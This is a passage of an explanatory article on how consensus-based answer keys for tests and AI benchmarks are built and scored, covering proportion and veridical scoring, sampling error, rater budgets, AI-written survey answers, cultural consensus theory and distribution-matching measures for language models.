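Mode scoring also favours whichever subgroup has more people in the norm group. Suppose the norm group has 70 women and 30 men, and 60% of the women answer "yes" to an item while 60% of the men answer "no". In total, 54 people answer "yes", so the label is "yes". The women average 0.60 on the item and the men 0.40. With 30 women and 70 men answering at the same rates, the label would be "no" and the averages would swap.

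Barchard and Russell point out that experts can be a minority who know more than the average person. They considered giving each subgroup its own answer key, but this assumes that all groups are equally knowledgeable, and using sex or ethnicity to score job applicants may be illegal. An expert key may not solve the problem either, because experts may differ in the same ways as the public.

They recommend proportion scoring instead. In the example, it reduces the gap between women and men from 20 percentage points to 1.6. With more than two options, a group can score higher on another group's key than on its own, so a minority doesn't always lose credit.

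Group size still has some effect under proportion scoring. If *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are the shares of groups A and B that choose option *j*, then

change in A's lead over B = (change in A's share of the norm group) × Σ(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)²

The squared differences can't be negative, so whenever the two groups answer differently, adding more of A's members to the norm group raises A's score relative to B's. The effect is small when the groups mostly agree. At the extreme, when everyone in A gives one answer and everyone in B another, each group's score is its share of the norm group. Barchard and Russell consider such a split unlikely on ability tests but possible for values and beliefs, which many statements in the common-sense study express.

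### Why the MSCEIT's authors changed the key

*The validity of the MSCEIT* still defended the test's scoring in 2012. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), Mayer, Caruso and colleagues explain why they changed their minds. They had originally argued that emotional expressions and language had evolved, so general agreement could identify the correct answers. After critics objected that this might miss particularly able people, they recommended proportion scoring with experts as the norm group. But researchers remained concerned about the scoring, and others found that the test measured people of low ability more precisely than people of high ability.

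They also considered asking the person in a photograph or story how they felt. This works for only some questions, and the person may have had an unusual reaction. Another option was to take all the answers from one theory of emotion, but not everyone would accept the theory, and even a good theory doesn't fit every case.

They chose veridical scoring, which justifies each answer by evidence or theory whatever most people choose. This is closer to how established intelligence tests work. Their procedure had five steps:

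1. The team wrote new items drawing on research about emotions.
2. Eight psychologists with doctorates and published work in the field received scoring manuals of 12 to 22 pages for each part of the test, summarising the relevant research.
3. The psychologists gave each response option full credit, no credit or, for some items, partial credit.
4. They discussed their disagreements, and four of them met in person.
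5. The team removed items that had no clear answer.

The panel's agreement still matters here, but only as evidence of which answer is correct. Its members could change their minds after reading the research or hearing a colleague's argument, whereas the 21 experts for the original test answered separately and their votes became the answer key.

The team also ran four studies with test-takers. First, 43 adults tried the question types and said what confused them. A pilot with 523 people reduced the test from 153 items to 111, and a study of 3,000 people in the United States and Canada led to a final version with 83 items. Finally, 221 people took both the old and new tests about two weeks apart. Their overall scores on the two tests correlated at 0.69, after corrections for measurement error and the narrow range of ability in the sample.

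The new key hasn't solved the problem at the top of the scale. The MSCEIT 2 has an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 76 to 94, but a score of 130 has one of about 115 to 145. Mayer and colleagues had tried to make precision more even across the scale by keeping harder items. They suggest that the problem may be common to tests of how well people understand other people.

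Veridical scoring also depended partly on the researchers' judgement. When a set of video items was too easy in the pilot, the team made it harder by removing all the partial credit that the panel had given. Because every item in the MSCEIT 2 is new, comparing it with the old test can't show how much the scoring matters. Scoring the same answers with both keys would measure this better.

The 3,000 participants also rated their own emotional abilities, and these ratings barely correlated with their test scores (−0.07). A designer who wants a more capable norm group therefore can't find one by asking people to rate themselves.

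### Models that outperform the people who set the standard

Language models have scored higher than people on tests of this kind. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

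None of the keys came from a survey of the public:

| Test | Source of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions (STEM) | Experts | 52% | 78% |
| Understanding emotions (STEU) | A theory of how people's views of events cause emotions | 60% | 78% |
| Recognising mixed emotions (GEMOK-Blends) | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work (GECo) | A classification of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
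| Managing other people's emotions at work (GECo) | A theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

A consensus key could have hidden the models' lead. Under proportion scoring, the credit for each answer is the share of people who chose it, so a model that always gave the official answer would score the same as people's average accuracy. On the test of managing other people's emotions, that is 45%. A model that always gave the most popular answer would score at least as high.

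Some official answers may still be wrong. Items that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, with a correlation of 0.46. These items may require more insight, but their labels may also be doubtful. The models could also have seen some of the published items in training, although they did best on the test of regulating one's own emotions, whose items are under copyright.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests and decide the correct answers. Across 467 people, the average score was 63% on the new versions and 62% on the originals. However, people scored 47% on ChatGPT-4's version of the mixed-emotions test, compared with 68% on the original, and rated its items as less clear. When people disagree with an answer key that a model wrote, their score alone doesn't show whether the model knows more than they do or wrote bad items.

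The same uncertainty arises when a model's consensus score falls from one version to the next. The table compares an older model with two possible successors on the earlier test, where the majority is right on 85 of 100 facts.

| Model | Correct on the 85 ordinary items | Correct on the 15 misleading items | Consensus score | Correct answers in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80 | 3 | 92 | 83 |
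| Better-informed successor | 84 | 12 | 87 | 96 |
| Worse-informed successor | 75 | 3 | 87 | 78 |

Both successors lose five points, although one has learned a lot and the other has got worse. An evaluator can tell them apart by checking only the 13 items on which each successor disagrees with the majority. The better-informed model is right on 12 of them and the worse-informed one on 3. If the items are factual, this takes much less work than checking the whole key.

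For opinions, there may be no facts to check, but it still helps to have the model predict the majority's answer. If its predictions stay accurate while its own answers drift away from the majority's, it probably understands what people think and disagrees with them. GPT-5's result in the common-sense study was mixed, since it often mispredicted the majority too. In a model meant to simulate people, a falling consensus score is a fault even if every new disagreement comes from better knowledge.

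## When a set of answers counts as a consensus

A consensus label should show the view held by most members of the group whose agreement sets the standard. It can fail to do so if the sample happens to be unrepresentative, if AI wrote some of the answers, or if the group has no shared view.

### Labels that a small sample gets wrong

The risk of a wrong label depends on how evenly the population is split. The table shows how often the majority in a random sample of 23 people, about the number per statement in the common-sense study, would differ from the majority in the population.

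| Split in the population | Chance that 23 raters give the wrong label |
|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 31% |
| 60 to 40 | 16% |
| 65 to 35 | 7% |
| 75 to 25 | 0.5% |

On the closest items, adding raters reduces errors only slowly. When the population splits 55 to 45, 101 raters still give the wrong label about 16% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 270 raters.

The designer has to infer the population's real split from the votes. For example, 12 of 21 raters agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up." The 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that agrees runs from about 37% to 76%, so the vote doesn't establish which side the majority is on.

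Wrong labels also make models harder to tell apart. Suppose sampling error has reversed 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no benchmark, and the models' mistakes are unrelated to these errors. A model that agrees with the population's real majority on 90% of items will score 82%. It gets 81 points from the correct labels and one from wrong labels that happen to match its mistakes. A model that agrees with the real majority on 80% of items will score 74%, so a ten-point lead shrinks to eight.

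Some designers accept a label only if agreement is strong. INDICA, a benchmark of everyday customs in India, requires at least four of five raters to agree. A practice that 80% of a group share will meet this threshold about 74% of the time, and one that only 60% share will meet it about 34% of the time. If a designer tests 100 practices of each kind, nearly a third of those that pass will have only 60% support.

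The rule can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. If 80% of the people in each of two groups share a practice, there is a 39% chance it will pass in one group and fail in the other.

Asking 20 people and requiring 16 to agree keeps the threshold at 80%, but a practice with 60% support now passes only 5% of the time. A practice with 80% support passes 63% of the time, less often than before, because its real support is exactly at the threshold. To include such practices reliably, the designer would have to lower the threshold as well as ask more people.

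### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Every extra rating on one item uses money that could have paid for another item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings. They used a simulator with three steps:

1. For each item, it sets the probability of each answer, following the pattern of disagreement in a real dataset.
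2. It draws answers for the human raters and for model A from these probabilities, so model A answers just as people do.
3. It draws answers for model B from the same probabilities mixed with random noise, so model B is slightly worse.

A good benchmark should show that model A is better. The researchers accepted a result as reliable if two equally good models would show a difference that large less than 5% of the time. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

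The researchers also compared several ways of scoring the models. Accuracy checks whether the model's most common answer matches the raters'. Total variation compares the percentages giving each answer, so it distinguishes a 55 to 45 split from a 95 to 5 split. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably separated the models when noise made up 30% of model B's answers, and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

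| Source of the disagreement pattern | Accuracy: ratings needed | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings needed | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments on social media | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content, rated in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
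| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. A single rating is a poor guide to the majority's view, but its errors affect both models and average out over thousands of items. With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items. In the simulator, each model also answers an item as many times as there are raters, and taking the most common answer hides much of model B's noise. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, model A scored higher 86% of the time with one rater on each of 2,500 items, but only 48% of the time with 50 raters on each of 50 items.

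Based on these results, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends that designers generally add items to measure whether a model matches the majority, and add raters to measure the range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings can be enough if the designer divides them well between items and raters. The paper also warns that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that more than ten may be necessary. Judging by the table, this warning applies mainly to measures of the range of opinion.

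The study tested whether a benchmark could tell two models apart, not whether each label was right, so it doesn't show that one rater is enough for a bottom-up benchmark. If the population splits 60 to 40 on every item, a label from one rater will be wrong 40% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer would score only 60%. It might still beat a worse model, but its score would be a poor measure of how well it knows the majority's view.

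The results for total variation are also hard to apply directly. With 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover six items, and with 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover just one. So few items are enough in the simulator because the same proportion of noise affects model B on every item. A real model might know a lot about weddings and little about funerals, which nobody could discover from six questions. Pandita and colleagues haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say would have cost more than their budget allowed.

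The simulator also treats all ratings as independent, although one person usually rates many items. Someone who finds one rude joke offensive will probably object to the next one too. A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, drew its simulated ratings from real people whose answers could be followed across items. In the toxicity data, one group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Separating the models by accuracy took 500 ratings when the researchers ignored this and 2,500 when they accounted for it.

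The common-sense study partly avoids this problem because each person judged a random selection of statements, so an unusually strict rater voted alongside different people on each statement. In a batch design, a few strict raters could decide the labels for a whole batch.

### Raters who let AI answer

For a consensus label, it also matters whether people wrote the answers themselves. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. It recorded typing, pasting and switching browser tabs, and looked for participants who had used a language model to help write at least one open-ended answer. The estimated share of such participants ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

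These figures are approximate because Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from a model, and each version of the survey had only about 50 participants. They also counted people who used a chatbot to correct their grammar the same as people who let it write everything. But the difference between the two platforms is too large for the small samples to explain.

Other estimates fall between these extremes. In a survey reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they had used language models to help with open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of submissions at one laboratory contained answers that evidently came from a model. Some participants had pasted phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

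Programs that fill in entire surveys on their own seem to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated respondents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk, but in 1% or less everywhere else. The automated respondents behaved more like older bots than like AI agents. Differences between types of platform in the quality of people's own answers had an effect several times larger than that of AI.

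According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it, so the comparison between platforms calls for some caution. However, Xu and Malkin also found far more problems on Mechanical Turk.

Some survey respondents who appear to be bots are people pretending to belong to the population being surveyed. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by the psychologist Leib Litman, who found people in other countries filling in surveys for money despite speaking little or no English. Their answers are human, but could be wrongly counted towards an "American" consensus.

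AI-written answers can distort a label more than careless ones. Suppose 40% of a population agrees with a statement, so the label should be "disagree". If a fifth of the raters click at random, 42% of answers will be "agree", and the label will usually be correct in a large survey. But if a fifth of the answers come from a model that always agrees, 52% will be "agree", and the label will usually be wrong. Asking more people won't help if the same share of them use the model.

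Real models don't agree with everything, but there is evidence of a similar bias. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than human answers from before ChatGPT. If enough raters submitted model-written answers, a divided population could appear to have a consensus. Models would then score well partly for resembling the chatbot the raters had used.

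The ratings in the common-sense study probably contain very little of this, because they date from two months before ChatGPT's release. Researchers who repeated the survey on Mechanical Turk today would have much more reason to worry.

Standard attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on a certain line, don't solve the problem because language models can follow them. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, giving clear instructions about AI and adding open-ended attention checks. A survey with only yes-or-no questions would involve almost no typing, so its designer might need to add an open question.

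Asking participants not to use AI can also help. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked appeared to use it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful because answer quality fell.

Researchers then have to decide what to do with suspicious answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed people who collect such data. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, about 57% excluded the answers, 27% kept them with a warning label and 25% analysed them separately. Excluding them is the obvious choice for a consensus label, but it could change the sample. If people who have trouble writing use chatbots more often, for example, their views will be under-represented.

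### Whether a group shares one answer key

A large sample of honest people may have no shared view. A majority vote can't reveal this, because it gives every item a label however the votes are split. Anthropologists face a similar problem when they study a community whose customs they don't know. They have to work out both the local answers to their questions and which people know those answers best.

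Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a statistical model for this purpose, known as cultural consensus theory. It relies on the fact that people who know the same thing tend to give the same answers. Two tennis players, for example, will agree about the rules of tennis more often than two people who have never played. The model makes three assumptions:

1. One answer key applies to everyone in the group.
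2. People answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same key or because a guess happens to match.
3. The questions are equally difficult, so each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to any of them.

The probability that a person knows an answer is their competence, *D*. Someone who doesn't know guesses at random among the *L* options, so

probability of a correct answer = *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*

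A person with a competence of 0.7 will answer a five-option question correctly 76% of the time, 70% from knowing the answer and 6% from lucky guesses. "Correct" means only that the answer matches the group's key, and competence measures knowledge of that key.

Suppose Ana and Ben answer yes-or-no questions, and Ana has a competence of 0.8 and Ben 0.5. They both know the answer to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the questions, and they always agree on these. On the other 60%, at least one of them is guessing, and a random guess matches the other person's answer half the time. This adds 30%, so they agree on 70% of the questions in total.

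The same reasoning gives the general formula for two people, *i* and *j*:

raw agreement = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

Rearranging it removes the effect of guessing:

corrected agreement = (*L* × raw agreement − 1)/(*L* − 1) = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ

For Ana and Ben, this is (2 × 0.70 − 1)/1 = 0.40, which is the product of their competences.

One pair isn't enough to find either person's competence, because 0.40 could also be 1.0 × 0.4. A third person makes it possible. If Carla's corrected agreement is 0.48 with Ana and 0.30 with Ben, then Ana's competence squared is 0.40 × 0.48 ÷ 0.30 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Ben's is then 0.5 and Carla's 0.6. The researcher can work this out without knowing any of the correct answers.

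With more people, the pairs far outnumber the competences to estimate, and because of sampling error, no set of competences fits every pair perfectly. Romney and colleagues use a form of factor analysis to find the competences that fit best.

### Testing for a single key

The extra pairs also let researchers test whether the group has a single key. If it does, one competence value per person should explain nearly all the corrected agreement. Factor analysis breaks the table of agreements into patterns, and each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. Romney and colleagues look for a first eigenvalue several times as large as the second, with the rest small. Everyone should also have a positive value on the first pattern, because a negative one would mean the person consistently answered against the group.

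They tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, so the data passed the test for a shared answer key. The students' competences, estimated only from how much they agreed with each other, had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It got one wrong because most of the students thought an actor named Burton had played Spartacus, when it was Kirk Douglas. The test can therefore show that people share an answer key, but the key may include mistakes they share.

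The contrast was clearer in a town in Guatemala, where 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The first pattern explained 69% of the variation in their agreement and the second explained 8%. Their average competence was 0.82. All 24 agreed that measles was contagious and arthritis wasn't.

Twenty-three people also sorted the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, a distinction that many writers had assumed was a shared belief in Latin America. This time the first two patterns explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. The researchers then analyzed the 12 people with positive values separately, in case there were two groups with different beliefs, but found no single answer key for them either.

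A bottom-up benchmark would still have labeled all 27 diseases. For example, it would have labeled diabetes "not cold", because 12 of the 23 people said it didn't need cold medicine. That vote alone looks like an ordinary close result. Only the level of agreement across all the diseases shows that these people had no common system for answering the question.

The test can miss a small group with a different key. Suppose 100 people answer yes-or-no questions about etiquette. Ninety know one set of customs perfectly, and ten know another set that gives the same answers to half the questions. The corrected agreement is 1 within each group and 0 between them, so the two largest eigenvalues are 90 and 10. The sample seems to share a single key, and the ten people get a competence of 0, as if they had guessed every answer. A designer who suspects that customs differ by region or age should test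 each group separately.

The common-sense data aren't suitable for this test. Each person judged so few statements that two raters had an average of about 0.6 statements in common, and more than half of the pairs had none. The statements also cover many topics, and someone who knows a lot about cars may know little about religion. To test for a shared key, a designer would need to ask the same people a whole set of questions on one topic.

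### Giving better-informed people more weight

If the data pass the test, the model uses the competences to work out the key. On yes-or-no questions, each person's vote has the weight

ln((1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ana's weight is 2.20 and Ben's is 1.10, so her vote counts twice as much as his. It would also outweigh the votes of five people with a competence of 0.2, whose combined weight is 2.03.

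Small samples can therefore give good results. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. With an average of 0.5, it takes 23 people. These numbers are low because the model assumes high agreement. A competence of 0.5 means that a person gives the shared answer 75% of the time, and the majority of 23 people will rarely be wrong when the population is split 75 to 25. The calculation does not show that 23 people are a reliable guide to a population split 55 to 45.

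Weighting makes sense when some people know more about a shared practice than others. Romney and colleagues mention a study of the Aguaruna, a people of Peru, in which women agreed more than men about the names of manioc plants. A benchmark about manioc would benefit from giving the women's answers more weight. Weighting would be harder to justify for matters of opinion, such as the aphorism about success, where the minority doesn't lack any shared knowledge.

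The Dawid–Skene model also gives more weight to reliable raters, but it makes less restrictive assumptions about raters' mistakes. It estimates how often each rater gives each possible answer for each possible true label, rather than a single competence per rater. It can therefore detect a rater who recognises every dog but calls half the wolves dogs. It has no equivalent of the eigenvalue test, though, so even when raters are divided, it assigns each item a label and counts the answers that disagree as errors.

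### Ten models in the World Values Survey

The original theory applies only to answers that fall into separate categories, such as true and false. *Cultural consensus theory* (Weller, 2007) describes an informal version with fewer assumptions that also works for rating scales. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) uses a similar approach to compare language models with respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and values.

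The researchers chose ten countries and 146 questions on 12 topics. By their measure, Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands have little ethnic diversity, while Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States have more. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, to answer each question as someone from each country would. They worded the request in six ways, which gave them 60 sets of model answers per country.

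Pothugunta and Lalor first analysed the models and people together, treating each set of model answers as another member of the country's population. Competence here means how close a respondent's answers are to the group's. People had the highest average competence on five topics, including migration, well-being and political participation, but some models scored higher than people on other topics. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the models understood the culture better. A model that always gives the typical answer can be closer to the group's answers than most real people are.

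Their competence score is based on a person's value on the first pattern, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, whereas in the original theory it is the proportion of answers the person knows. The formula drops the value's sign, so someone who consistently answered against the consensus could get a high score.

They then analysed people and models separately and made two comparisons. One was how often the models' consensus answer matched the people's, after rounding both to the nearest point on the scale. The other was how much of the variation the first pattern explained in each group. A positive difference means that the models agreed with one another more strongly than people did. The researchers describe three patterns:

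- In a consensus gap, the models agree with one another less than people do and often miss the people's answer.
- In a heterogeneity gap, the models agree with one another more than people do, but often on a different answer.
- In consensus inflation, the models usually find the people's answer but agree on it more strongly than people do.

| Pattern | Topic | Matching answers, less diverse countries | Matching answers, more diverse countries | Difference in agreement, less diverse countries | Difference in agreement, more diverse countries |
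|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus gap | Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −30.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Heterogeneity gap | Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +15.0 points | +20.2 points |
| Heterogeneity gap | Economic values | 32% | 28% | +8.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Consensus inflation | Corruption | 88% | 80% | +12.1 points | +22.8 points |
| Consensus inflation | Religious values | 80% | 100% | +17.6 points | +16.7 points |

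The consensus gap appears mainly in the less diverse countries. The change in agreement on well-being was the only difference between the two groups that remained statistically significant after correction for testing 12 topics. Each group has only five countries, so smaller differences would have been hard to detect.

The well-being questions that the researchers list are more about living conditions than culture. They cover how often a household has gone without food, medicine, cash or safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. If nearly everyone in Japan answers "never", they agree because few of them have had these experiences, not because they share a belief. The models' answers show errors about living conditions or the response scale, but hardly a lack of cultural knowledge.

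The low match on science and technology is partly due to the scale. Those questions have ten possible answers, while the questions about corruption have four. If the models' consensus is 7 and the people's is 8, it counts as a complete miss. Measuring the distance between the two answers would show how far off the models were.

A simpler explanation for consensus inflation is that the researchers asked how "someone from" a country would answer, which invites a model to describe a typical person. Ten experts on Greece asked the same question would probably agree with one another more than Greeks do. The 60 sets of answers also came from only ten models, five of them versions of Qwen, so they were far from independent. When the researchers analysed each wording separately, the topic still mattered more than the wording, but that analysis doesn't remove the similarities between related models.

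Strong agreement among the models isn't a problem if a benchmark only tests whether they choose the majority's answer, which they did more than 80% of the time on corruption. But if researchers use the models in place of survey participants, 60 nearly identical answers would make the population look much less divided than it is.

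## Matching the spread of opinion instead of the majority answer

A majority label doesn't distinguish a 55 to 45 split in opinion from a 95 to 5 split. If "yes" is the majority answer to two questions with these splits, a model that always says yes gets a perfect score on both. A benchmark can preserve the difference by comparing the share of people who gave each answer with how often the model gives it.

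### The distance between two distributions

The usual measure is total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × Σ |*P*ᵢ − *Q*ᵢ|

where *P*ᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i* and *Q*ᵢ is the model's share for the same option. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. It also equals the smallest share of people who would have to change their answers to match the model's distribution.

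A model that always says yes has a distance of ½ × (|0.55 − 1| + |0.45 − 0|) = 0.45 from a 55 to 45 split, but only 0.05 from a 95 to 5 split. The table adds three models that vary their answers.

| Model's share of "yes" answers | Distance from a 55 to 45 split | Distance from a 95 to 5 split | Majority answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2 of 2 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 of 2 |
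| 51% | 0.04 | 0.44 | 2 of 2 |
| 49% | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0 of 2 |

Majority scoring gives full marks to three very different models and no marks to a fourth that is nearly identical to one of them. The fourth model, which says yes 49% of the time, misses both majorities, but it describes the divided population far better than the model that always says yes.

Measuring the distance between a model's answers and the spread of human opinion takes more raters than finding the majority label, because chance affects the percentages as well. If the population splits 55 to 45, the answers of 23 raters will be about 0.08 away from that split on average. A model that matched the population's split exactly would seem to be wrong by the same amount. The percentages also don't show how firmly people hold their views. Fifty-five firm believers and 45 firm opponents can produce the same split as 100 people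 who can hardly decide. The slider ratings collected by Ying and colleagues could reveal this difference.

Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. If everyone picks 4 on a five-point scale, a model that always picks 5 and a model that always picks 1 both have a distance of 1, the maximum. Wasserstein distance measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's answers, so it gives these models distances of 1 and 3. It suits ratings better, as long as the steps on the scale are roughly equal.

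### A score for each statement

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how strongly people agree about each statement in the common-sense study. They reused the names of the scores for individual respondents, but here the scores belong to the statement. If *d* is the share of raters who agree with it, then

consensus = 2 × |*d* − 0.5|

awareness = the share of raters who correctly predicted the majority's answer

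commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is twice the distance between the majority's share and 50%, so it runs from 0% when the raters divide equally to 100% when they are unanimous. A 55 to 45 split gives 10%, and a 95 to 5 split gives 90%.

The paper's worked example is "Experience is imperative to run a country." Of 22 raters, 19 agreed, so *d* is 0.864 and consensus is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5), or 73%. Twenty-one of the 22 predicted that most people would agree, so awareness is 95%. The square root of 0.73 × 0.95 is 0.83, so the statement is 83% commonsensical. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up," so its consensus is 14%. Its score would have been only 38% even if every rater had predicted the majority correctly.

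To get a comparable score from a language model, the researchers treated the model as a whole population. A model's answers are drawn from probabilities, so they can differ when the same question is repeated. Each answer is treated as coming from a different imagined person, called a silicon sample. If the probability of a yes is 70%, about 700 of 1,000 silicon samples will answer yes.

Of GPT-3.5's silicon samples, 95% agreed with the statement about experience, but only 40% predicted that others would agree. These figures give the statement a consensus score of 90%, an awareness score of 40% and a commonsensicality score of 60%. Its commonsensicality score among people is 83%.

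This method assumes that a model's probabilities reflect how common a belief is. But a model could answer yes half the time because it has learned that people are divided, or because it doesn't understand the statement. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of the assumption and base it on earlier studies in which models approximated public opinion.

The score also ignores which side the majority is on. A statement scores 100% if every person accepts it and predicts that others will too. It also scores 100% if every silicon sample rejects it and predicts that others will reject it. The two populations would appear to match perfectly, although their total variation distance is 1. The statement-level score can show whether a model identifies which statements unite people, but checking what people think about those statements requires a separate measure.

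### How closely silicon samples matched people

Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlation between the human and silicon scores across all 4,407 statements. The best models, Falcon-180B, Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B, had correlations between 0.41 and 0.43. GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.33, but the newer GPT-4o had one of only 0.13. LLaMA-3-8B had a slightly negative correlation, and five other models had no significant correlation.

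A correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, but not whether they are close. Falcon-40B had a fairly good correlation of 0.37, yet its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 52.7 points, the largest error of any model. Flan-T5-XXL had the smallest, at 21.4 points.

Flan-T5-XXL's silicon samples also resembled people in the kinds of statements they agreed on. Both agreed with one another more about facts than about opinions. Gemini Pro 1.0 resembled people less. Its silicon samples agreed more strongly about figures of speech than about literal statements, and more about abstract ideas than about everyday life, while people did the opposite.

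Even the scores from human raters were not very stable. The researchers repeatedly split the raters into two random halves, scored every statement separately in each half and compared the results. The average correlation, known as the split-half reliability, was 0.60. They use this as the baseline for the models, and it may seem like the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

But 0.60 isn't the ceiling. Each half had only 11 or 12 raters per statement, while the models' scores were compared with those from all 23 or so. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable a measure becomes when its length doubles:

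reliability of the full sample = (2 × 0.60) ÷ (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

A second survey of the same size should therefore have a correlation of about 0.75 with the first. A perfect predictor would match the population's scores exactly, so only the errors in the original survey would lower its correlation, which would be √0.75, or about 0.87. The best model's correlation of 0.43 is nearly three quarters of the baseline but only about half of this maximum.

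The calculation assumes that the two halves measure the same thing equally well, and that their sampling errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The data meet these conditions only roughly, because small samples make people look more united than they are. If a population is evenly divided, its true consensus is 0%, but a sample of 23 raters will show about 17% on average, and a sample of 11 or 12 will show about 24%. The ceiling could therefore be somewhat above or below 0.87.

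In this study, a combination of models explained more of the variation in human scores than a single model did. Falcon-180B's scores explained 17%, and a regression on all 35 models explained 36%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.60. However, the regression used human scores to weight the models, information that was not available to a single model's silicon samples.

### Describing a spread and reproducing it

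GPT-4o may know more about where people disagree than its low correlation suggests. Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a model is certain of its answers to both questions, consensus is always 100%, and awareness is 100% if the two answers match and 0% if they don't. The statement's score can then only be 100% or 0%, and it doesn't measure how divided the model's imagined population is. Nguyen and colleagues found scores clustered at these extremes for several models, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.0.

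They suspect that instruction tuning is the cause. Developers take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This can make it favour one answer over all the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that tuned models could still state a distribution when asked, even though their individual answers did not follow it. Tuning could make the top answer more than a million times as likely as the next one. Raising the temperature setting makes less likely answers more frequent, but undoing this effect would have required a temperature near 17, and the maximum available was 2.

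Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *Emulate or Estimate?*, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. For imitation, each model answered many times in its own words as a survey participant, and another model sorted the replies into the four answer options. For estimation, the model stated what percentage of people would choose each option. They compared three base models with their tuned versions, for the general public and six narrower groups. The table shows the average total variation distance from people's answers, so lower is better.

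| Model | Imitation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo-3-32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 0.142 |

Giving every option an equal share would have given a distance of 0.271. All three tuned models did much worse than this at imitating people, but two of them did better than their base versions at estimating the percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly half the error of equal shares. The model that sorted the free-text replies made some mistakes, which add to the imitation errors, but it sorted the replies of both base and tuned models.

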